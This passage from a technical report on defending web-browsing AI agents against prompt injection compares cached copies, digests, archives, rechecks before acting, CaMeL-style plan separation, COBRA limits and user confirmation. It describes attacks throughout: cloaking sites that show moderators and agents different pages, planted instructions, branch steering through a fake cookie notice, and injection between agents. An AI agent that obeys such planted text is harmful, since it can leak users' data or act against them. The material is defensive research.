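| AWS Web Search | Stored pages | Does not fetch the page live |
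| Google URL context | Stored pages first | Fetches the page live |
| Anthropic web fetch | Live page or cached result | Fetches the page live |

Google's tool fetches the live page when a page is too new for the index, and anybody can create a new page. An application that relies on the stored copy to give the moderator and the model the same text is therefore unprotected for new pages. The metadata shown in Google Cloud's *URL context* includes only each page's address and whether retrieval succeeded, not whether the text came from the index or the live site.

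Even a tool that uses only stored pages may replace its copies. If the moderator reads Monday's copy and the model reads Tuesday's, the page may have changed in between. Both have to read the same version to prevent this, and none of these companies' guides describes a way to request a particular version. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that results may not include the time when OpenAI stored a page, and that no particular page has a guaranteed refresh schedule.

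On Amazon Bedrock, the moderator and the model should also use the same region. AWS runs a separate search and fetch service in each of three US regions and does not share index data between them, so two regions could hold different copies of a page.

The moderator also needs access to the stored text. OpenAI's developer guide explains how to list every address the model consulted, but not how to get the pages' text. If a separate moderator opens those addresses, it reads the live pages, while the model may have read stored ones. Anthropic's tool avoids this problem by returning the text.

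A stored page has not necessarily been checked. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the pages in Codex's cache as "crawled and sanitised", but OpenAI's documentation doesn't support the claim that they are sanitised. It says that cached search reduces exposure to prompt injection from live pages but that users should still treat the results as untrusted, and OpenAI's guide to offline search warns that stored pages can contain malicious instructions.

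Vaughan also describes a compromise that OpenAI added to Codex in June 2026. In "indexed" mode, Codex runs live searches but can open only pages whose addresses OpenAI's servers have approved. Users can't add addresses to the approved list, and a company can require the mode for all its employees. Vaughan recommends it to people who switch between cached and live search, but notes that the short excerpts in live search results can contain planted instructions. Vaughan's account doesn't make clear whether Codex opens the approved pages live. If it does, a page's content may have changed since OpenAI approved its address.

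### Checking a link against an independent index

OpenAI also uses an index to decide which links an agent may open without asking. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a defence against data leaks through URLs. A malicious page might cause an agent to open a URL that contains the user's email address or the title of a private document. The site's owner could then read this information in the server's log, even if the agent never mentioned it in the chat.

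A list of trusted sites does not fully prevent links from leaking a user's secrets, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Before opening a link automatically, OpenAI's system checks whether an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. If it hasn't, the agent looks for another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the same mechanism covers navigation in the Atlas browser and in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.

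This check leaves all three gaps open. The crawler's record shows that the address existed, but the page may have changed since then or may look different to the agent. OpenAI states that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy. The index could also help check content if it stored a digest of each page, but the agent would then have to reject or recheck every page that had changed.

Anthropic pursues the same purpose with a simpler rule that limits Claude's fetch tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. This keeps Claude from building an address out of private data. The permitted addresses include those in earlier search results and fetched pages, so a page's author can still direct Claude to another page.

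### Digests for a second download

Sometimes the model's provider has to download a file again, perhaps because the file is too large to include in a request. The moderator can then pass on a digest of the bytes it checked, and the second fetcher can refuse any file that doesn't match, as Carlini and colleagues proposed for datasets. This closes the time and fetcher gaps but not the reading gap. The model also has to wait for the whole file, since the fetcher can't compute the digest until the last byte arrives.

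Browsers already do something similar for files that a page loads from other servers, using a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard called Subresource Integrity. W3C has formally recommended the first version. According to *Subresource Integrity* (2026), W3C's draft of the second version, encryption can confirm which server sent a file, but anyone who controls that server can still change the file. The page's author therefore puts a digest next to the file's address, and the browser refuses to use the file if the digest of what it downloads is different.

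The standard protects a page's author from whoever hosts the file, but a moderator usually needs protection from the author, so the moderator has to supply the digest. The current draft also covers only the two page elements that load scripts and linked files such as style sheets. W3C expects to extend it to others, including images, embedded pages and ordinary links.

Under the Subresource Integrity standard, a browser that supports none of the digest algorithms an author used accepts the file as if it had no digest. This lets authors adopt new algorithms without breaking their pages in old browsers, but it would be dangerous in a moderation system. A program that enforces a moderator's decision should refuse the file instead. A more useful rule lets an author list several digests for one file, which a moderator could use to approve two versions of a document. A software module, also called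 *Subresource Integrity*, applies the standard to files that a program fetches.

*RFC 9530*, by Polli and Pardue, defines HTTP headers that let a server send a digest with its response, which helps the recipient notice accidental damage in transit. A client can ask for a digest, but the server may ignore the request. Polli and Pardue caution that the headers are not a general protection against malicious tampering, because somebody who alters the response in transit can replace the digest too.

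A dishonest website can send one page to the moderator and another to the model, each with a matching digest. The model's fetcher should therefore compare its download with the moderator's digest and ignore the server's.

Polli and Pardue also point out that one resource can have several valid digests, because the bytes depend on the format and compression the server chose. If the moderator and the model receive the same article with different compression, digests of the compressed bytes won't match. Both programs should decompress the article before computing the digest.

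Digests work best for files that seldom change, such as a PDF or a published software package. A news page with rotating advertisements may no longer match its digest within seconds. As with old image datasets, most mismatches are likely to be harmless, but a digest can't show which ones are.

Commercial tools offer little support for this design. Anthropic lists settings for its fetch tool such as permitted sites and a maximum length, but not an expected digest. For PDFs, however, the response contains the file itself. An application that moderated a PDF earlier can compare the digest of that copy with the digest of Claude's copy to see whether the file changed, but only after Claude has read it.

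### Archived snapshots

A web archive stores a page as it was at one moment and gives the copy its own address. The moderator and the model can then fetch the copy separately and receive the same content, as long as the archive never alters it and sends the same copy to every visitor.

The University of North Texas's web archive has a copy of an early draft of W3C's *Subresource Integrity*. The original carried a notice that it "may change at any moment", but the archived copy preserves one version.

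Some publishers provide fixed versions themselves. W3C gives each published draft a dated address and uses a second address for the newest version. A check on the dated address should remain valid as long as W3C doesn't change old drafts, but a check on the second may no longer be valid when the next draft comes out.

An application that uses an archive or a publisher's dated versions has to trust whoever keeps the copies. It could also store a digest and check later downloads against it. The digest should be taken from the archived copy, because an archive may add a banner or rewrite links, and a digest of the original page might then not match.

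### How the designs compare

"Closed" in this table means that the moderator and the model can't receive different content for that reason.

| Design | Time gap | Fetcher gap | Reading gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch once, extract once, share the text | Closed | Closed | Closed | The developer has to run a fetcher and keep copies, which go out of date |
| Send the same bytes or fixed file to both | Closed | Closed | Open | Uploads and differing size limits |
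| Read from a shared cache or index | Closed only if both read the same version | Closed if both use the same store | Closed only if both receive the same extracted text | Old or missing pages |
| Use an index, with live fetches for missing pages | Open for missing pages | Open for missing pages | Closed only if both receive the same extracted text | Little control over which copy the model reads |
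| Test a second download against the moderator's digest | Closed | Closed | Open | Refusal of harmless changes |
| Fetch an archived snapshot | Closed if the archive keeps it fixed | Closed if the archive treats visitors alike | Open | Trust in the archive, and many missing pages |
| Check that an index has seen the address | Open | Open | Open | Warnings about new links |
| Pin the network address only | Open | Open | Open | Very little processor time |

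The last two designs are still worth having because the link check helps keep private data out of web addresses and pinning protects the developer's network.

### Scripts, images and logins

A single download rarely contains everything a person would see on a page. The browser often fetches scripts and images afterwards, and a script can add text that was not in the download. If the application stores only the page's code, the scripts and images can still change.

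The simplest way to keep the copy fixed is to leave out script-generated content and linked pages. Anthropic's fetch tool does not support pages that generate their content with JavaScript, and Google's URL context tool retrieves only the addresses in the request, not the pages they link to. The drawback is that the model may miss most of a page that depends on scripts.

An application that needs the complete page can open it once in a browser, wait for the scripts to finish, and save the text and a screenshot. The moderator and the model should then receive the page in the same form. Running untrusted scripts also causes further requests, and each needs an address check. The Python package described above can't provide that check because it covers only requests made through its own clients.

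Any link that the model opens later is a new fetch and has to go through the whole pipeline.

Pages behind a login are harder to handle because a public index or an outside moderation service can't reach them. The application could fetch them with the user's credentials, but it would then be storing private material and perhaps sending it to another company. It would also have to avoid sending the credentials to a different site if the page redirects. For sources that its offline search can't reach, OpenAI suggests uploading the document or pasting the text, which also gives the moderator and the model the same fixed material.

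### Staleness, storage and rights

A fixed copy can mislead a model without any attacker. In July 2026, Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* described a developer's attempt to use a new Slack feature. Claude's tool returned a cached copy of older documentation, which Claude mistook for the current version. Anthropic acknowledges that cached results may be out of date and includes a retrieval time with each result, but does not specify whether this is when the tool contacted the website or when it read the cache.

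Storing text is cheap by comparison. Anthropic uses 10 kilobytes as the size of an average web page and 500 kilobytes for a research paper in PDF form. At those sizes, one million copies would take up

1,000,000 × 10 kB = 10 GB for web pages

1,000,000 × 500 kB = 500 GB for papers

SHA-256 digests of one million copies, at 32 bytes each, would need only 32 MB. Screenshots and saved scripts would considerably increase the storage needed for the copies themselves.

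Copyright and privacy can be bigger obstacles, as they are for image datasets, and a provider's terms may add restrictions. AWS, for example, forbids customers to extract, store or reproduce content from its search results in bulk. An application can reduce these problems by deleting each copy soon after the model reads it and keeping only the digest. The digest can't restore the text, but if somebody later produces a copy of the page, it can show whether that copy is the one the moderator checked.

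### When the moderator misjudges the right copy

A matching digest proves that two copies are identical, but not that they are safe. In these designs, if the moderator misses a planted instruction, the model receives it unchanged.

Suppose that 1,000 pages are harmful and that a moderator recognises 90% of the harmful pages it receives. The operators of 200 of them send the moderator a harmless version and the model the harmful one. With two fetches, the model receives all 200 of those pages and a tenth of the rest:

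200 + 0.1 × 800 = 280 harmful pages

With one shared copy, those 200 operators have to choose a single version. Even if they all send the harmful one, the model receives at most

0.1 × 1,000 = 100 harmful pages

The shared copy prevents at least 180 failures in this example. The other 100 are the moderator's mistakes, which pinning or storing the content would not reduce.

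## Designs for live pages and for checks that fail

Buying, booking and logging in require the live page, because a stored copy can't take an order or accept a password. Even if the moderator and the model first read the same copy, the site can change the page while they are deciding, and the agent's click goes to the live site.

### Checking again just before acting

A second check shortly before the click catches many of these changes. Suppose that a page changes at random, once an hour on average, and that the changes are independent of each other. The chance of at least one change in a window of w seconds is

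1 − e^(−w/3600)

For an agent that takes ten seconds to decide, this is

1 − e^(−10/3600) ≈ 0.28%

The check that Jiang and colleagues added to a browser agent leaves about 0.13 seconds before the click, which reduces the chance to

1 − e^(−0.13/3600) ≈ 0.004%

The risk depends heavily on how often the page changes.

| Average time between changes | Chance of a change in 10 seconds | Chance of a change in 0.13 seconds |
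|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.012% | 0.00015% |
| One hour | 0.28% | 0.004% |
| One minute | 15% | 0.22% |
| Five seconds | 86% | 2.6% |

The chance of a change grows with the number of actions in a task. With 20 actions on the page that changes hourly, the ten-second windows total 200 seconds, and the chance of at least one change during those windows is 5.4%. The second check reduces the total to 2.6 seconds and the chance to 0.07%.

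This arithmetic covers only accidental changes, but an operator who wants to mislead an agent chooses when to change the page. When Jiang and colleagues changed a page on purpose, they hit the remaining window in 2 or 3 of every 1,000 attempts, whereas random hourly changes would hit it about once in 28,000.

The formula also leaves out the fetcher gap, which does not depend on time. If a site shows the agent a false price from the start, the second check reads the same false price and passes.

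If a moderator reviews the page, the second check has to come after its verdict, because the page can change during the review. Any new text needs moderating too. On a page that changes every few seconds, this cycle could repeat indefinitely, so the program should recheck only the facts the action depends on, such as the price and the seller.

### Comparing the agent's page with other copies

Comparing the fetched content with what other visitors receive can reveal a fetcher gap that a second check would miss. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already make a similar comparison. Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. Attackers have fooled this check by rerouting internet traffic, then used the certificates to impersonate other people's sites.

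CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) therefore requires certificate authorities to confirm the result from several places on the network. No certificate authority or browser maker voted against it. According to SwissSign, a certificate authority, the rule took effect in September 2025 and will require five places from December 2026. The forum notes that existing systems do this for millions of certificates a day.

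Repeated checking is therefore practical at a large scale, but comparing web pages is harder. A certificate authority looks for a specific proof of control that should be the same from every location, so a mismatch is a strong warning, whereas web pages often differ for harmless reasons. The rule also protects against attackers who can reroute only part of the internet's traffic, but a dishonest site owner controls every response and can send the same harmless page to every checker the site recognises.

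An AI pipeline therefore has to include the agent's own copy in the comparison. Duan and colleagues trusted the crawler's copy and suspected the user's, because the cloakers they studied wanted to deceive people. When the target is an agent, the agent's copy is the suspect one, and the best reference is a copy that a person received.

Most of the added work comes from the extra visits. Duan and colleagues visited each address six times as a crawler to learn how much the page normally varies. At that rate, an agent that opened 20 new pages for one task would cause 120 additional visits. Duan and colleagues warn that crawling on demand could become a huge amount of work as the number of users grows, and suggest that search engines take it on or that smaller operators crawl only suspicious sites. The comparison takes little computation because their system compares short signatures instead of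 whole pages.

Such signatures work well for detecting search spam, where the two copies usually have little in common. But a 20-word instruction planted in a 2,000-word article would barely change the signature. To protect an agent, the comparison has to detect small additions, but legitimate pages also have many of these, such as a new advertisement or a different recommended article.

The pages that most need live access are the hardest to compare. Another fetcher can't load a user's shopping basket without the user's login, and an honest shop may quote different prices in different countries. Opening a one-time login link for comparison may use it up. Comparison is more practical for the public pages that an agent reads before it buys, such as a product description.

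Even there, it is hard to automatically obtain a reliable copy of what a person would see. Wang and colleagues showed that a site can distinguish browsing agents from people, so a second agent posing as a person may also receive the version served to agents. The user's own browser is a better source, but then the user has to open the page.

### Separating the plan from what the agent reads

Designers can also assume that the agent will sometimes read a harmful page, and limit what that page can make it do. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that plans and uses tools but never reads outside content, and another that reads outside content but has no tools.

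This stops a web page from instructing the planning model, but the page can still supply false data. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this flaw and CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a Google DeepMind system that addresses it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

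In Willison's example, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends a reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and retrieves the email.
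3. The reading model extracts the address. The interpreter stores it in a variable without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source. Because the email is untrusted, the address is untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy to the recipient. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

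If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because no step of the program forwards anything. If it contains a false address for Bob, that address reaches the fifth step, where the policy can stop it.

The tags follow data through every calculation. If the program computes a value y from x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, then

sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ sources(x₂) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

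A summary of one trusted file and one web page therefore still counts as partly from the web. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the tags also record who may read a value, so a policy can stop the agent from sending a private document to an outsider. Each policy is a small function that takes the requested tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

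CaMeL writes the plan before it fetches anything, so neither a time gap nor a fetcher gap can add a step to it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such systems, that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. If the program labels a web page as untrusted, replacing the checked copy c(u, t₁, f₁) with a different copy c(u, t₂, f₂) leaves every trusted value unchanged. The guarantee depends on correct labels, so a developer who marks a whole website as trusted loses it for that site.

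CaMeL checks tool calls against its policies one at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. This check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending sequence of steps, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

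### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo, the test environment Lilienthal and Hong also used. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system the paper introduces, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test setup, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

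CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as it did without a defence.

CaMeL fails some tasks partly because its planning model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, whereas an ordinary agent can call a tool, look at the result and adjust. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) got reasonable results only after they added a description of each tool's output format. Even then, CaMeL lowered the completion rate on professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better planners lose less.

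Peters-Gill and colleagues found a weakness in systems where one agent calls another. Suppose a coordinating agent gets text from a database and includes it in a request to an agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treats everything in the request as coming from its user, so it trusts any instruction planted in the database text. This can happen even if each agent runs CaMeL correctly. They fixed it by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by having the interpreter block any instruction that contains a tool's output.

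They tested both versions on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, with 949 attacks per model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

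The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% and then to zero. Almost all the improvement came from two older models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without defenses, so this test can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks, since other researchers have used attacks that adapt to the target to break every leading model they tested.

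### When a page chooses between planned actions

Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model never sees the screen, so it writes a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

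Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. With five attempts at each task, the system solved 62 of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved working normally. It solved only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The 57% figure is therefore useful only if something can recognise which attempt succeeded.

Branches also give web pages some influence over what the agent does. A page can't add an action to the plan, but it can deceive the model that reads the screen, whose answer determines which branch the program follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, the agent clicked on an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice, because the plan included a step for closing such notices.

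The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and asking a separate model to confirm what the first one saw. Attacks got past both checks, and stricter versions interfered with legitimate pages. Comparisons between visitors had the same two problems. The system already used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the second model raised this to 6.57 times.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that a fixed plan alone gave little protection. The attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against an agent with a fixed plan, compared with 94.4% against an ordinary agent. Their system, COBRA, also sets limits for each branch before the agent sees any page. These can restrict which sites the agent may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. Separate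 software checks every outgoing web request and tool call against the limits.

COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full test and blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs. Part of this success follows from the scoring, since an attack counted only if the agent's action violated the limits in force, and a harmful action within those limits would not have counted.

The limits also need a description of what each request to a site does. In another test, COBRA had only the set of sites the agent was allowed to contact, and 14 of 19 attacks succeeded because they misused a permitted site. When it also had a list of each site's operations, it blocked all 19. Few sites publish such a list, and owners who earn money from human visitors may not want to.

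COBRA also reduces the number of tasks the model completes. With Claude Sonnet 5 as both planner and reader, it completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, while the same model working normally completed 51.0%.

If a buyer sets a $600 limit for a plane ticket, COBRA could block a $700 order only when the airline's website sends the price with the order. If the order contains only the ticket's identification number, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where it may confuse the airline's price with one in an advertisement. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably enforce a spending limit in that case.

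### Asking the user to confirm

For actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment, the system can ask the user first. Willison doubts that this works if it happens often, because people who constantly have to approve actions may start to approve everything. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this problem. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag.

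Even an attentive user may approve the wrong thing if the site shows the user and the agent different pages. Suppose an agent asks for permission to pay the invoice at a web address. The user opens the address, sees the right supplier and bank account, and approves. If the site gave the agent a different account number, the money goes to that account. The user checked c(u, t₃, f₃), the content sent to the user's browser at the time of approval, but the agent used c(u, t₂, f₂).

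The confirmation should therefore show the account number and amount from the payment the agent is about to make, instead of a link to the page. It should not rely on a model's summary, because text on the page may have influenced the summary too. A screenshot from the agent's browser would also show the user the agent's version of the page, but not instructions hidden in the page's code.

Waiting for an answer also gives the page more time to change. If the user takes ten minutes to respond, the chance that the hourly page changes in the meantime is

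1 − e^(−600/3600) ≈ 15%

The program should therefore check the page again after the approval and pay only if the account and amount still match what the user approved.

Foerster and colleagues suggest that users could approve a whole plan before it runs, which would interrupt them less. But their plans averaged 213 lines of code, more than most users could review. The user would also be approving a rule, such as "buy the ticket if it costs at most $600", before anyone knew the price the site would show.

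### False answers from a permitted plan

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still give a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks whether a child's car seat has ever been recalled, and the agent plans to open the manufacturer's page, summarise it and show the user the summary. If the site serves AI agents a page that falsely says there have been no recalls, the summary will repeat this. CaMeL's policies would not block the answer, because the agent has called only the planned tools and sent nothing to an outsider.

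CaMeL would not have prevented the result of SPLX's hiring test either, but its interpreter's tags could have helped the agent tell the recruiter that each score relied on a page the candidate controlled.

COBRA has the same limit when an agent writes text. Software that checks the destination and type of a request may be unable to distinguish a helpful comment from an abusive one posted to the same forum. Zingrillo and colleagues excluded two attacks from one of their tests because stopping them would have required judging what a comment meant.

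Some tasks can't have a fixed plan because the page contains the steps. If a user asks an agent to follow an online installation guide, the planning model can't write the program until it has read the guide, and reading it removes the separation that protects the plan. The moderator then has to judge the same copy of the guide that the planning model reads, and the user should approve any step that would be hard to undo.
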